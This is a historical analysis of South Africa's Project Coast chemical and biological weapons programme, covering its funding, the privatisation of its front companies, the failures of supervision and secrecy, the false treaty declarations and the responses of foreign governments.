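Hennie Bruwer, the forensic auditor in Basson's criminal case, calculated that the military allocated R418.2 million to Project Coast between April 1983 and February 1992. Delta G and RRL together cost more than half that amount.

| Recipient or purpose | Cost to Project Coast (million rand) |
|---|---|
| Delta G | 127.5 |
| RRL | 98.4 |
| Protective suits | 66.0 |
| Protechnik | 10.6 |
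| Lifestyle Management | 8.0 |
| Data Image, for copying records on to disk | 1.4 |
| Organochem | 0.6 |

The project's auditors had checked paperwork but not inspected what the money had bought, so these figures are better evidence of what the SADF paid than of what it received. Just over R49 million of the amount for suits went to one supplier, Technotek, between 1990 and 1993, after South African troops had left Angola, so this spending is weaker support for the defensive case than it appears.

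The state spent about R40 million on land, buildings and equipment for Delta G, R50 million on running costs, and R37 million, more than a quarter of the total, on privatising the company.

### Selling the laboratories to their managers

The SADF wanted to distance itself from Delta G as early as 1989, when Medchem Consolidated Investments, which Mijburgh directed, became Delta G's majority shareholder. Gould says that Malan, the finance minister and others approved the privatisation at a meeting in April 1990. But Liebenberg's letter proposing the terms to Malan dates from August 1991, so the ministers may have agreed in principle before they saw the final figures. Liebenberg wanted to complete the sale before Malan left office at the end of that month.

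Secrecy limited who could buy the company. Liebenberg argued that an outside chemical firm would be able to work out what Delta G had been making. The existing shareholders already knew, but they could not persuade a bank to lend them the money. His solution was for the SADF to cancel its contracts with Delta G and pay compensation, which the buyers could then use to complete the purchase:

- the SADF would pay R37 million for five years of cancelled contracts;
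- the buyers would pay R14 million for the land and buildings;
- they would also settle a R12 million debt for R8 million.

The buyers would owe R22 million and receive R37 million, which left them with a chemical factory and R15 million in cash.

The state compensated Delta G for the cancelled contract as it normally would an independent supplier, even though it had built and paid for the company as a front. Liebenberg's terms also ended the SADF's control over who could be a trustee of the Mijburgh family trust. This suggests that the military had previously kept some control over Mijburgh's interest in the company, much as the blank forms gave it some control over the shares in RRL.

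RRL went to its managers in a similar way. Liebenberg wrote that the new owners had to have a positive attitude towards the SADF and that key staff should stay. Swanepoel's company took 75 per cent and an employees' trust took the rest. The company took over a state loan of R12.25 million, which it could repay over eight years, with no interest for the first three.

Swanepoel told the TRC that he had invested R50,000 in RRL shares in about 1989 and received R4 million for them on privatisation. His gain appears even larger in Bruwer's figures. RRL's shareholders received about R18 million, about half of which went to a company listed under Swanepoel's name (R4.7 million) and a trust bearing his name (R4.5 million). Immelman and Spamer received R2.3 million each. Van Rensburg is not on the list, although Liebenberg had described him as a 20 per cent shareholder.

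Prosecutors charged Basson over both sales, alleging that he shared undeclared business interests with Mijburgh and Swanepoel. The judge acquitted him, finding that the parties had acted openly, that ministers had examined and approved the scheme, and that WPW had no stake in Medchem. Gould and Folb point out that Mijburgh and Swanepoel were never charged, so they never had a chance to defend themselves in court. Barend du Plessis, the finance minister who approved the terms, testified that he had not been told that Mijburgh was Malan's nephew, though nobody has shown that Malan benefited.

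Basson was acquitted, but the sales were still a poor deal for the public. The Department of Agriculture later bought RRL's site, which by Gould's count meant the state had paid for the same facility three times. A subsidiary of the American company Dow Chemical eventually acquired Delta G.

Delta G also continued its secret work after privatisation, including making the illegal drug MDMA. In July 1992 Mijburgh quoted Basson R840,000 for a tonne. About a week later Knobel, the military's chief doctor, confirmed the order in writing and gave Mijburgh provisional immunity from prosecution. The SADF had supposedly ended its research contracts nearly a year earlier.

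### Weapons knowledge in private hands

Protechnik is an example of how a purely defensive business could become a source of weapons. It made small amounts of chemical agents to test masks and suits, a legitimate part of protective research. While Lourens ran the company, one of his partners, the Belgian businessman Charles van Remoortere, introduced a customer who wanted a shell that would form nerve agent in flight. Lourens built a prototype. He said that the customer saw it but it was never delivered, and that he did not report the approach to the military.

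Gould thinks the customer was probably Nahum Manbar, an Israeli arms dealer whom a Tel Aviv court later sentenced to 16 years in prison for selling Iran materials for chemical weapons. Lourens managed the company himself, so he did not have to hide the work from an employer, as a state laboratory employee willing to take on such a job would have.

Van Remoortere bought Protechnik in 1993 to protect his other businesses, which depended on its contracts. He was uneasy because he would be both selling protective clothing to the SADF and testing it. He also thought a foreigner should not control such a company, and pressed the military to take it over. Armscor bought it in September 1994. By 2005 it was the only small-scale facility South Africa had declared under the CWC, and it was open to regular international inspection.

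Mijburgh owned the company that copied Project Coast's technical records on to optical disks. He told the TRC that he did not know what had happened to the disks. Some RRL scientists admitted keeping their own reports despite orders to hand them in. The American and British governments worried that expertise might reach Libya.

At least one other country tried to recruit the programme's scientists. Some time after 1993, Lourens introduced Immelman to a group of Syrians in Johannesburg, two of whom said they were generals, one serving and one retired. They discussed chemical and biological warfare, and the South Africans offered to visit Syria and assess its laboratories. Immelman said he never heard from the Syrians again. A former official of the National Intelligence Agency's non-proliferation unit told Gould that the agency had not known about the contact.

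RRL's collection of bacteria also went missing. The microbiologist Mike Odendaal said that when he left the company he gave it to Immelman, believing Immelman would destroy it. But in 2002 Goosen tried to sell bacterial cultures and his own services to the United States. He hoped for $5 million and permission for himself, his family and some former colleagues to live and work there. An intermediary, the retired general Tai Minnaar, asked for $200 million.

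The offer was partly a bluff. Minnaar claimed to have 189 strains of anthrax, but Odendaal said RRL had only ever held 45, only one of them virulent. Goosen did supply a sample of a genetically modified bacterium from RRL, however, and American government scientists confirmed that it was what he claimed. American officials decided against the purchase and told the South African police, who searched Goosen's laboratory and found nothing incriminating.

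Privatisation was one reason the material was no longer under official control. The SADF sold RRL without first securing its cultures, and Gould found no records to confirm that anyone had ever destroyed them. But Goosen had already lost control of RRL five years before the sale, and any laboratory can lose track of cultures that its staff carry away.

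## Secrecy and the failure of supervision

The officers who ran Project Coast withheld information from both their staff and their superiors. They told staff only what they needed to know, so that a careless or disloyal employee could reveal only a small part of the programme. They also limited what superiors learned to preserve plausible deniability, so that a general or a minister could later say he had not known. Malan, for example, admitted authorising the programme but said he had never authorised the use of its chemicals, the Mail & Guardian reported.

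These practices affect supervision very differently. An organisation can apply a need-to-know rule strictly and still supervise its work well, as long as the people who run and check the work can see all of it. General Dirk Verbeek, who directed the SADF's counter-intelligence from 1988, said at Basson's trial that a secret project's security officer had to know about every deal, foreign bank account and safe house to do the job. Plausible deniability rules out this kind of supervision, because a superior who wants to be able to deny something has to avoid finding out about it.

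### Need-to-know in the laboratories

Schalk van Rensburg told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1998) that the secrecy rule at RRL was stricter for junior staff than for senior staff. The directors met almost every day and let information slip. Researchers received military instructions by word of mouth, usually from André Immelman, the head of research. Mike Odendaal, the microbiologist, formally worked under van Rensburg but took his military orders from Immelman, and van Rensburg knew little about them.

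Delta G's scientists had to lock their offices even to walk down the hallway, though most of them learned what their colleagues were researching from tea-room gossip. One scientist complained to his wife one evening about tensions at work, and his boss reprimanded him for it the next day. Some scientists concluded that the company was listening in on their homes.

But security was also careless. Staff were supposed to sign an oath of secrecy, and van Rensburg told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that he never did. He thought the document sounded sinister, made an excuse when someone asked for it, and heard no more about it. He also said that Basson volunteered what the poisons were for, although nobody dared to ask him.

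The rule made it easy for each scientist to assume that somebody else was doing the defensive work. Van Rensburg repeatedly asked Wynand Swanepoel, RRL's managing director, why the company did no protective research. He got a clear answer only in early 1991, more than six years after he had joined, when he was told that such work was not RRL's job and took place elsewhere. This was partly true, since Protechnik was testing protective clothing. Odendaal testified in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Hearings* (1998) that the SADF had ordered larger stocks of several dangerous bacteria. One reason he heard was that Jan Lourens needed them to test filters. That may also have been partly true, but Odendaal handed the stocks to Immelman and could not check where they went.

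### A committee with one expert

The management committee included the chief of the SADF, the Surgeon General and the heads of finance and intelligence. After the front companies began operating, it met once a year to approve the budget and otherwise only in emergencies, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*. Basson was the committee's secretary, prepared its documents and was its direct link to the companies, so it learned about his work mainly from him.

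General Knobel said Basson reported only in broad terms because the committee's other members lacked the scientific background for more detail. He also said the project had to study too many chemicals for the committee ever to discuss particular experiments. Gould disputes this, because the technical reports show that the companies considered few chemicals as weapons. A committee of non-scientists could have asked about each one.

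According to Knobel, a technical working group compensated for the committee's ignorance. The committee would approve a broad area of study, the group would work out the staff, laboratories and experiments needed, and the committee would then approve the cost. The group supposedly consisted of Basson, the companies' managing directors and some of their scientists. But Basson was the only constant member. The others changed from one meeting to the next, which Knobel attributed to the need-to-know rule. Many of the scientists who testified at Basson's trial had never heard of the group, and Gould concludes that it existed only in name.

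The committee's security group may not have existed either. General Rudolph Badenhorst, who headed military intelligence from 1989 to 1991, was officially a member but said he never attended a meeting. He did not attend management committee meetings during those years either, because he was busy investigating the CCB.

At the Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearing, Wendy Orr, a commissioner and doctor, said to Knobel that the committee had made decisions about substances without an expert. He replied that it had one, Dr Basson. She asked whether he would now want additional, independent advisers. Knobel said he would probably appoint someone like Peter Folb, the pharmacologist who was advising the commission, and rely "totally and completely" on his integrity. The chairman asked what would happen if that person turned out to be another Wouter Basson. Knobel then conceded that several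 experts would have been safer, but said South Africa had hardly any.

The shortage was real, but the SADF had more experts to choose from than he suggested. Mechem had studied chemical weapons for the SADF since 1960, and Mechem's head had written the relevant chapter of the SADF's command manual. By the late 1980s Brian Davey was also designing the defensive training. Either of them could have told the committee whether RRL's research looked defensive without knowing the names of Basson's foreign suppliers.

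Members could also have visited the laboratories. Knobel went to Delta G once, on a Sunday, and to RRL twice, after working hours. He agreed in testimony that he could only take Basson's word on whether Basson had exceeded the mandate. He also said that he and others had consulted international experts, and that he had asked the National Intelligence Agency to question Basson.

### Audits on paper

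Basson told the TRC that he had never controlled the project's money. He said the committee set an annual budget, Knobel authorised large payments in writing, and a finance official released the funds. But Major Hercules Orffer, who arranged the foreign transfers at military intelligence from 1987 to 1990, said Basson would telephone from his car, pull up outside the headquarters, hand him a brown envelope containing transfer instructions and drive off. According to Orffer, Basson's signature was enough to move millions of rand.

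Brigadier Hein Pfeil, the internal auditor from 1984 to 1988, checked that the transfer papers had the right signatures and that spending stayed within the budget. He saw neither invoices nor proof that equipment had arrived. He checked Infladel's office equipment against the SADF's records, but nobody counted the scientific equipment or the chemical and biological agents at RRL. His audit therefore could not reveal whether a laboratory was sending poison to a police death squad or to a mask-testing centre.

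The external auditor, Pierre Theron, never inspected the facilities either. He testified that the project officer in clandestine deals has to be above reproach, because an auditor usually has little to rely on except that officer's word. The SADF's inspector-general once asked for an independent audit, but Basson advised the committee against it on security grounds and, according to Knobel, the need-to-know rule prevailed.

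Van Rensburg gave a less flattering account of Theron. He said an auditor at Infladel had told him that P. W. Botha chose Theron, a personal friend, to prevent a repeat of the scandal over secret propaganda spending in the late 1970s. In early 1991 van Rensburg and two other RRL directors went to Theron with doubts about how Swanepoel had acquired the company. Theron told them to stop asking questions. He said he was "exceedingly nervous" about anyone causing trouble, because an ANC government might discover that his firm had audited the front companies. Van Rensburg had lost his job and a large payout by the time he gave this account, so he was hardly neutral, but two colleagues were at the meeting and could have contradicted him. When van Rensburg took the matter to the Auditor-General's office, it offered to act if he first supplied proof and affidavits.

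Two senior officers tried to impose controls. Badenhorst made officers who ran secret projects justify their spending in detail, and gave the Auditor-General's staff free access to the accounts. He could not apply these rules to Project Coast because it belonged to the medical service. He then refused to take responsibility for money he could not trace. In June 1990 the chief of the SADF moved the project's budget to the finance staff.

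Vice-Admiral Paul Murray, who took over as head of finance, found no contracts in the files for the payments his department was making. He asked Knobel for them in July 1992 and received a list from Basson. Later he heard that the contracts were in a safe, or that the only person with access to them was abroad. In September he also asked for the committee's minutes. He received a letter in November saying there would be no point in reading them, because the committee approved only broad guidelines. Knobel had signed the letter, but Basson, whose spending Murray was investigating, had written it.

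Murray failed to get the minutes, so some of the meetings may never have taken place. Gould compiled a list of committee members from minutes dated January 1993 to January 1995, and she could not verify whether the committee met in earlier years. These were selected minutes, so the absence of earlier ones is weak evidence that there were no earlier meetings.

### The security officer and the ethics committee

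Johan Theron, one of Project Coast's several security officers, had confessed to killing prisoners for Barnacle. He testified that he could not see any of Basson's transactions. Verbeek's rule required a security officer to know everything, but Basson's lawyers explained that Theron reported to Basson, the project officer. Theron could check on junior staff but had little chance of checking on Basson, who most needed supervision.

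Van Rensburg said that another security officer, Colonel Jackson at RRL, told him about a personal cheque for R15,000 or R25,000 from Protechnik to Swanepoel. Van Rensburg, who had not seen the cheque, reported it to Pierre Theron and heard no more. Jackson lost his job soon afterwards. The testimony does not establish that the cheque was improper or the reason for his dismissal.

The animal ethics committee at RRL might have been a stronger check, because it had to approve every project that used animals before the work could start. Gould writes that its chairman, Van Rensburg, could not enter the laboratory where the most toxic experiments were done, but Van Rensburg testified that the company first refused him access and then gave in when he said he could not do the job without it. He went two or three times, always with advance notice, and admitted that this was not a proper way to inspect.

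Better access would not have solved the main problem, which was that an ethics committee that considered only the animals could approve a humane experiment even if its purpose was to help murder people. The committee existed partly so that RRL could assure the outside world that its animal research met international standards. Van Rensburg said he often reduced the number of animals in a study and the suffering it caused. He did not describe refusing a study because of the poison's purpose, although he knew that some of the work was meant to kill people without leaving a trace.

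### Several chains of command

Basson answered to the Surgeon General on medical matters and to the head of Special Forces on military ones. Eight office-holders could also order products from him directly, including the Minister of Defence, the police commissioner and the head of civilian intelligence. Basson said at his bail hearing that he often went two or three months without seeing Knobel.

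Malan helped create this arrangement. At a meeting of security chiefs in 1987, he had Basson describe the new tear gas and told the heads of the other services to contact Basson directly if they needed it. Knobel, who attended on behalf of the previous Surgeon General, was surprised that Malan would discuss the project outside the SADF. When he objected afterwards, he learned that the minister had made his decision.

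Knobel said he raised the matter twice more with General Geldenhuys, then chief of the SADF. The first time, Geldenhuys told him it was not his concern. Two months later Knobel became Surgeon General and Basson's formal superior, and Geldenhuys told him to leave it alone. Basson was also treating cabinet ministers, and when Knobel asked about those visits, Basson cited medical confidentiality. Liebenberg, who later became chief of the SADF, sometimes adjourned the committee's meetings to talk to Basson in private.

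Because so many people could give Basson orders, Knobel could plausibly disclaim anything he had not ordered himself. However, his testimony is inconsistent about when he knew this. He said that a second chain of command had been "well-known for quite a long time", but also that he realised there was more than one only after he began working with the National Intelligence Agency in September 1994. He may have meant that he had known about the other orders but not their purpose. Even after September 1994 he was slow to act, partly, he said, because the agency was unsure which of four men called Basson its information referred to. The TRC's chairman called this approach "very cavalier".

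Knobel also signed papers that others could read as approval. In 1998 a lawyer for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission asked him about a letter of May 1991 that carried Basson's reference number and Knobel's signature. The letter mentioned a special operational side to the work, which the lawyer suggested meant poisons for murder. Knobel replied that he had not meant that when he signed it.

In *South Africa's Project Coast*, Bale suggests that an unofficial command structure may have operated alongside the management committee. Knobel offered another possibility, that Basson himself started this second channel. The best evidence against Knobel's version is what happened when one of the programme's engineers tried to report the weapons.

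### What happened when Lourens complained

In early 1993 Jan Lourens went to Knobel and described the poison-carrying screwdrivers and walking sticks he had made. Lourens testified that Knobel said he knew nothing about the offensive work and that Basson had "another reporting line". Gould writes that Lourens then tried to see Roelf Meyer, whom she calls the Minister of Defence, although Eugene Louw held that post by January 1993. In her account, Meyer would not meet Lourens but spoke to his lawyer and sent him back to Knobel that afternoon. Knobel refused to see him and directed him to Liebenberg. Liebenberg told Lourens there was no story to tell and said, "those toys are mine, I want them back". Lourens buried the weapons on his farm instead.

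Knobel gave the TRC a different account. He said he met Lourens at Meyer's request and denied ever refusing to see him. Lourens told him at the meeting about Liebenberg's "toys". Knobel then reported the weapons to the management committee, with Liebenberg present, but did not tell the members that Lourens had named Liebenberg. Liebenberg said he did not believe the report, and the other members showed no concern.

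Knobel's version clears him of ignoring Lourens, but if it is true, the whole committee heard in 1993 that someone had made murder weapons on Basson's orders, and did nothing. It also means that Knobel took the complaint to a meeting chaired by the man it implicated and left out the most important part. Gould, who had minutes from that period, thinks the committee never discussed the weapons.

Basson later supported Lourens on the main point. The Mail & Guardian's *Basson* (2001) reported his testimony that he had told Lourens to make the devices at Liebenberg's request. Basson had an interest in saying he had followed orders, but Lourens had named the same general three years earlier. Together, their accounts make it likely that Liebenberg knew about the weapons, whether or not the committee did.

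### Why the scientists stayed

Good pay and time for their own research helped keep many scientists at the companies, but van Rensburg's testimony shows how one person could have several motives. He turned down the first two approaches from RRL. He was then at the Medical Research Council, where money for basic research was running out, and Daan Goosen offered him a modern laboratory that would eventually be funded by commercial contracts. He believed that border troops had been poisoned. He also thought an army had to understand "dirty tricks" to detect them, and that nobody planning anything sinister would recruit a known liberal like him.

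Van Rensburg realised within two weeks that the work was offensive. By then Goosen had told the directors that anyone who let the side down would be dead. Van Rensburg took the threat seriously, thought Goosen was passing on someone else's words, and stayed for seven years.

He also told himself that he could do more good inside. He said the fertility project took up about 30 per cent of RRL's research capacity, which left less for finding ways to kill people. This defence is hard to accept, because he suspected that the fertility vaccine was itself meant for secret use on black South Africans. He said that he and his colleagues had agreed never to release an untested product, and that he would have handed over a harmless substitute if Swanepoel had insisted. Nobody can check that intention, and he had applied for amnesty when he described it.

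Immelman began to question his work some time after the mid-1980s. Basson assured him that the State Security Council, the cabinet committee that directed security policy, had approved every project. Immelman accepted this without knowing what the council was. Swanepoel often reminded him to stay on good terms with Basson. Immelman eventually realised that his poisons were probably killing people, and said he became resigned to it. The company found a church minister for staff with troubled consciences, and van Rensburg thought the minister had a security clearance.

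Basson's comparison with a gun dealer, who is not to blame for a customer's crime, also gave the scientists a moral argument. It has some force for a junior chemist who made an ingredient without knowing what it was for, but not for Immelman, who handed over poison already hidden in chocolate and drink so that victims would take it unknowingly. Van Rensburg said that after operators made mistakes in trying to kill Frank Chikane, Immelman also had to train them to use the substances.

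Gould found that some scientists instead decided that the good of developing animal vaccines made up for the harm of supplying weapons. The vaccines were real, so this justification was easier to believe than a pure cover story. It also gave the scientists a reason to keep the whole company going, including the part that made poisons.

People at each level could blame someone else. Scientists blamed the users, Knobel pointed to other lines of command, and committee members could say they had never seen the details. The TRC found that nobody at its hearing would take direct responsibility for the programme, and it could not determine exactly who was responsible.

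### "Has military application"

RRL's researchers received little direction under Swanepoel, who told the TRC that he knew nothing about the scientific work and dealt only with administration. The microbiologists started projects that interested them and used the phrase "has military application" to get approval.

Scientists in Project Coast presented ordinary research as military. They could do so because the managers who read their proposals wanted to see a military purpose and could not judge whether it was real.

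Adriaan Botha's sheep vaccine shows why the misleading label was not harmless. To make the vaccine, he needed a bacterial toxin that kills sheep, and he genetically modified another bacterium to produce more of it. The same method could have been used for a weapon, so his proposal was accurate about the work's potential but misleading about his purpose. Botha and his supervisor, Odendaal, believed they controlled the research completely. Nobody asked Botha to turn it into a weapon, so their ability to refuse was never tested.

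A supervisor could have learned little from the label alone, because it did not show whether a researcher wanted a vaccine or a weapon, or who would own the results. Odendaal made a similar point about anthrax when the TRC asked whether RRL could have turned its in-house studies to military use. He said that working with an organism gives a scientist experience that can serve any purpose.

### Did secrecy disable supervision, or did the generals want it weak?

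Gould and Folb write that Project Coast operated "beyond ordinary political, military and financial controls". Koblentz argues that extreme compartmentalisation let Basson get around the usual checks on secret military programmes. Because Basson controlled staff, research, budgets and purchasing, he could manipulate his overseers. Gould doubts that one officer could have done this alone. She infers that his superiors, including the Minister of Defence, agreed to minimal checks, probably so that they could deny knowledge later.

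Koblentz's explanation fits much of the financial evidence. Sanctions gave the SADF a genuine reason to hide its payments, because foreign banks could have frozen the money. Pfeil said he audited every top-secret project the same way, so his superficial checks were not a special favour to Basson. Badenhorst and Murray also tried to tighten control, which suggests that not everyone in the command wanted it loose.

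But Koblentz's explanation fits the officers above Basson less well. If secrecy had only kept them uninformed, one would expect them to act once they learned that supervision was weak. Yet Malan gave other services direct access to Basson, and Geldenhuys told Basson's superior not to interfere. Liebenberg wanted his "toys" back, and Badenhorst's new rules covered military intelligence's other secret projects but not Project Coast.

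Knobel testified that the committee did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with, or which bank accounts he used. The judge summed up its attitude as "We give the money. You bring the product." Almost the only firm rule anyone could recall barred Basson from carrying chemicals on commercial flights.

This is strong evidence that the committee chose not to know about purchasing, but weaker evidence that members chose not to know about murder. A general might sincerely want to hide a Belgian supplier from foreign spies without suspecting that RRL was poisoning chocolates. Much of the case for deliberate deniability also depends on Knobel, who benefited from saying that his superiors had kept him out. The most likely account combines both explanations. Secrecy gave Basson his freedom, and several of his superiors knew about that freedom and protected it, but Liebenberg is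 the only one for whom there is good evidence that he understood what Basson was doing with it.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is a useful comparison because it was at least as secret. The state arms company, Armscor, built six bombs from uranium enriched by a separate body, the Atomic Energy Corporation. Both organisations had their own specialists, so no officer was the only person who understood the work. Serving SADF officers handled the nuclear project's security. The product was also much easier to count than poisons or bacteria, and after South Africa dismantled the bombs, international inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with the production records. This suggests that secrecy does not by itself make supervision impossible. But the nuclear programme's accounts have not been examined in a criminal trial, as Project Coast's were in Basson's, so its finances may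 look cleaner partly because fewer people have checked them.

Between 1988 and 1990 the SADF moved the defensive part of Project Coast to Armscor, which developed protective equipment with Protechnik as its main contractor. That work left behind a laboratory that South Africa could later declare and open to inspectors. But Armscor was also a partner in Project Keyboard, which put CR into weapons for the SADF. Armscor's involvement did not make the work defensive, though it may have made the work easier to account for.

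## What South Africa declared, what other states knew and what the courts decided

The senior officers meant to supervise Project Coast did not stop its offensive work, but people outside the SADF also had chances to expose or stop it. South African diplomats described the country's biological research to the other BWC members. American officials first met Basson in 1981. After his arrest in 1997, South African investigators and judges could question the people involved.

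### The declarations of 1993 and 1995

The BWC's yearly confidence-building measures include a form on which each government is asked to describe any offensive or defensive biological programme it has run since 1946. South Africa submitted this form in December 1993, while F. W. de Klerk was president, and again in 1995, under Nelson Mandela. Both times the government stated that it had no past offensive programme.

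| | 1993 declaration | 1995 declaration | Evidence from the TRC and Basson's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive work | None | None | RRL put poisons and bacteria into food, drink and cigarettes |
| Dates of defensive work | 1990 and 1992 | 1987 to 1992 | RRL was recruiting by 1984 and lost its military contracts in 1991 |
| Agents studied for detection | "A selected number of organisms" | Seven named agents, including two viruses | RRL had no facilities for work on viruses |

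The 1993 entry was very short. Officials wrote that scientists had produced some organisms in 1990 to study detection, masks and clothing. They also reported research in 1992 on microbes whose enzymes break down parathion, a pesticide.

In 1995 officials moved the programme's declared start back to 1987, which still left out earlier years for which lists of RRL's projects survive. They also declared work on *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium that can kill sheep, and presented it as a response to the "potential hazard created by genetic engineering". The work was probably on Adriaan Botha's sheep vaccine, which he had labelled military to win approval and which the government now called defensive.

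The two viruses on the 1995 list, yellow fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, are harder to explain. Gould asks whether another laboratory was involved. She looked into a claim that the American Centers for Disease Control had shipped dangerous viruses to Basson, and found that the viruses had gone to South Africa's National Virology Institute, which worked openly on natural diseases. A government with something to hide would have little reason to declare work more dangerous than its laboratory could do. An official may have copied a standard list of biological warfare agents without checking what RRL had handled.

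The list also included anthrax and cholera, and RRL certainly had both. But André Immelman's 1989 sales list shows that he gave anthrax spores and cholera bacteria to covert operators. The government named both agents correctly but misstated what RRL had done with them. Other BWC members could not have detected this from the form, because each government reports its own purpose and nobody checks it.

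### The claim that nobody had authorised the weapons

American and British diplomats urged South Africa to admit the offensive side of the programme. Princeton Lyman, the American ambassador at the time, told Gould that South African officials were "adamantly opposed" to this. They argued that any offensive use had not been properly authorised and had gone against official policy. The government maintained that RRL's scientists had acted on their own, and it still did when Gould finished her thesis in 2005.

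This defence has some merit. The form covers programmes, and a government could argue that crimes by a few employees are not a programme. RRL's microbiologists chose many of their own projects. The judge at Basson's trial accepted that Basson had not known about the poisons on the sales list. If so, Immelman supplied them without his project officer's knowledge.

But the project's own papers list offensive biological weapons among its objectives, which contradicts the defence, and the SADF paid for nearly all of RRL's work. The former police minister and police commissioner also pleaded guilty to trying to kill Frank Chikane. If the poison came from RRL, as seems probable, people at the top of the police supported its use, whatever the scientists' managers knew.

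The "unauthorised" defence would also fail in law. A state is generally responsible for what its officials do in their official roles, even when they exceed their instructions. The BWC also requires each member to prevent others from making biological weapons on its territory, so the defence would at best have changed which violation South Africa had to explain.

### Did disclosure restore trust?

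By the late 1990s South African diplomats were helping to lead efforts to strengthen the BWC, even though their government had not corrected its declarations. Rappert and colleagues use this history to question the common assumption that openness produces confidence. They draw on dozens of interviews and on focus groups with civil servants, professional bodies and campaigners. Participants in the focus groups often found a lack of transparency acceptable. Rappert and colleagues conclude that confidence in South Africa's commitment to the treaty did not depend mainly on facts about Project Coast becoming public.

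In contrast, Gould and Folb open their UN study by saying that the government's transparency about the programme helped South Africa take a leading role in the treaty negotiations, much as openness about its nuclear bombs had helped it take one in nuclear disarmament.

The declarations support Rappert and colleagues' argument. Most of what became public came from a drugs arrest and from the TRC hearing, which the government had tried to close. Gould adds that Western governments had little wish to embarrass a delegation that was useful to them in Geneva. But the hearing was public, and by the end of 1998 any foreign diplomat could read far more about Project Coast than the official forms contained. Interviews can show that people tolerated the remaining secrecy, but not how much trust South Africa would have had without the hearing.

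### What foreign governments could see

In May 1981, on his first recorded trip abroad, Basson met William Augerson, a senior health official at the Pentagon, at a medical conference in San Antonio, Texas. According to Basson's notes, Augerson called a chemical attack "an ideal tactical weapon" for fighting terrorists.

Augerson denied this. He recalled a South African doctor who said he worked for an airline, asked to speak privately, and told stories about chemical and biological weapons among Soviet-allied forces in Angola. Augerson said he gave no advice and reported the conversation to American military intelligence. He suspected that Basson had attributed his own ideas to other people to impress his superiors. Augerson had an interest in denying the remarks, but Basson also gave the SADF's commanders a false picture of the American programme after this trip. By both men's accounts,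 an American official knew in 1981 that a South African doctor was interested in these weapons.

Basson went on to Taiwan, where officers at the army's chemical school briefed him on their training. Gould is surprised that "the Chinese" received him, given China's support for the ANC. She seems to have confused Taiwan's government with Beijing's, since Taiwan was friendly with South Africa.

Several more signs emerged over the next few years. Daan Goosen, RRL's first managing director, said that in 1984 or 1985 he gave the American Food and Drug Administration plans of the laboratory and talked about research on nerve agent antidotes. In about 1985 a CIA officer asked General Chris Thirion, a senior South African military intelligence officer, whether Basson was now the "main brain" in chemical and biological warfare. Thirion replied that Basson worked on countermeasures. Two men who said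 they were FBI informers claimed to have reported from 1985 on Gideon Bouwer, a South African trade attaché in Los Angeles. They said Bouwer boasted of acquiring biological weapons with the help of Larry Ford, an American gynaecologist.

Together, these signs look stronger than they are. Goosen's and Thirion's accounts both point to defensive work, which was legal. Ford knew General Knobel and lectured to Project Coast scientists, but when they tested samples he said contained toxins, they found only common fungi. Gould found no evidence that Ford supplied cultures. A foreign analyst in 1986 would have had good reason to ask questions but little proof of an offensive programme.

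#### The Swiss connection

The relationship with Switzerland is better documented because the Swiss parliament investigated it. Jürg Jacomet, a Swiss arms dealer who passed himself off as an intelligence agent, helped Basson buy gas masks in the mid-1980s. Basson testified that Peter Regli, later the head of Swiss intelligence, had arranged an official helicopter for him on one visit and let him enter the country without going through customs.

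Jacomet also brokered Basson's purchase of methaqualone. According to an SADF document that Knobel wrote, the management committee told Basson to find an improved form of the drug quickly, because secret purchases would become harder once South Africa had signed the CWC. In late 1991 Basson began negotiating with a Croatian minister for 500 kilograms. He said he brought it to South Africa on 23 December 1992, a few weeks before the country signed.

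More than a million dollars of the SADF's money got stuck in Jacomet's Croatian bank account. Basson said he tried to recover it with bonds that turned out to be forgeries. Swiss police arrested him in Basel in December 1993, the same month his government told BWC members that it had no offensive programme to declare. They held him for three weeks, until the SADF sent someone to pay his bail. Prosecutors at his trial thought he had invented the Croatian deal to hide missing money. The story did account for the money, but it was an unflattering one for Basson to invent because it showed South Africa rushing to evade a treaty it was about to join.

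The Swiss parliamentary committee reported in 1999 that Regli had not taken part in Project Coast. But it criticised him for trusting Jacomet too easily and was unhappy that his service had worked in such a sensitive area without political control. It also explained that the service wanted South Africa's information about Soviet military equipment from the war in Angola.

### The protests of 1994 and 1995

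On 11 April 1994, two weeks before South Africa's first democratic election, the American and British ambassadors went to see De Klerk and his defence minister. According to a briefing that Knobel later wrote for Mandela, they said they were fully aware of what the programme contained. They had reservations about the 1993 declaration and worried that weapons knowledge would spread. When they saw De Klerk again on 22 April, he told them that a defensive programme had been justified and that he would not destroy its data, which he called a national asset.

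The protests came four months after the false declaration. This suggests that even untrue declarations can be useful, since the two governments now had a specific statement to challenge. They chose to challenge it privately. Any BWC member can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but that would have meant a public confrontation just as South Africa was ending apartheid.

The ambassadors were most concerned that Libya might acquire South African knowledge or recruit South African scientists. From March 1993 Basson consulted on a planned railway line in Tripoli and later on building hospitals. Basson, Philip Mijburgh, the owner of Delta G, and Christopher Marlow, the lawyer who had bailed Basson out in Basel, also founded a company for Libyan business. Marlow testified that the company's work was purely commercial. So did Sol Pienaar, the businessman who had introduced Basson to his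 Libyan contacts, one of whom was an intelligence agent.

Nobody has shown that Basson gave the Libyans any weapons knowledge, though his associates were not neutral witnesses. In January 1995 the Americans and British protested a third time, and Lyman recalled that Basson's travels were the hardest subject. The two governments urged South Africa to re-employ him so that the military could control him. Mandela's government also treated his expertise as more dangerous outside the army than inside it, and took him back that year. He was still on the state's payroll when police arrested him two years later.

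### Why the protests came so late

Gould thinks the United States and Britain knew enough to object much earlier but did not because of Cold War interests. American governments condemned apartheid in public but valued South Africa as an opponent of Soviet influence. The country lay on a major oil route, and together with the Soviet Union it produced about 90 per cent of the world's platinum-group metals. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the year Malan approved the project, and soon asked Congress to lift its restrictions on covert aid in Angola. In 1982 his administration approved the sale of 2,500 electric shock batons to South Africa.

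The background convincingly explains why Washington would have been reluctant to complain, and the Swiss report shows one Western intelligence service making the kind of bargain Gould describes. But this does not show that anyone in Washington or London had evidence of offensive work in the 1980s and decided to ignore it. Augerson told Gould that Americans might have been willing to help with defence in return for information about Soviet weapons, but he could not imagine anyone knowingly helping an offensive programme.

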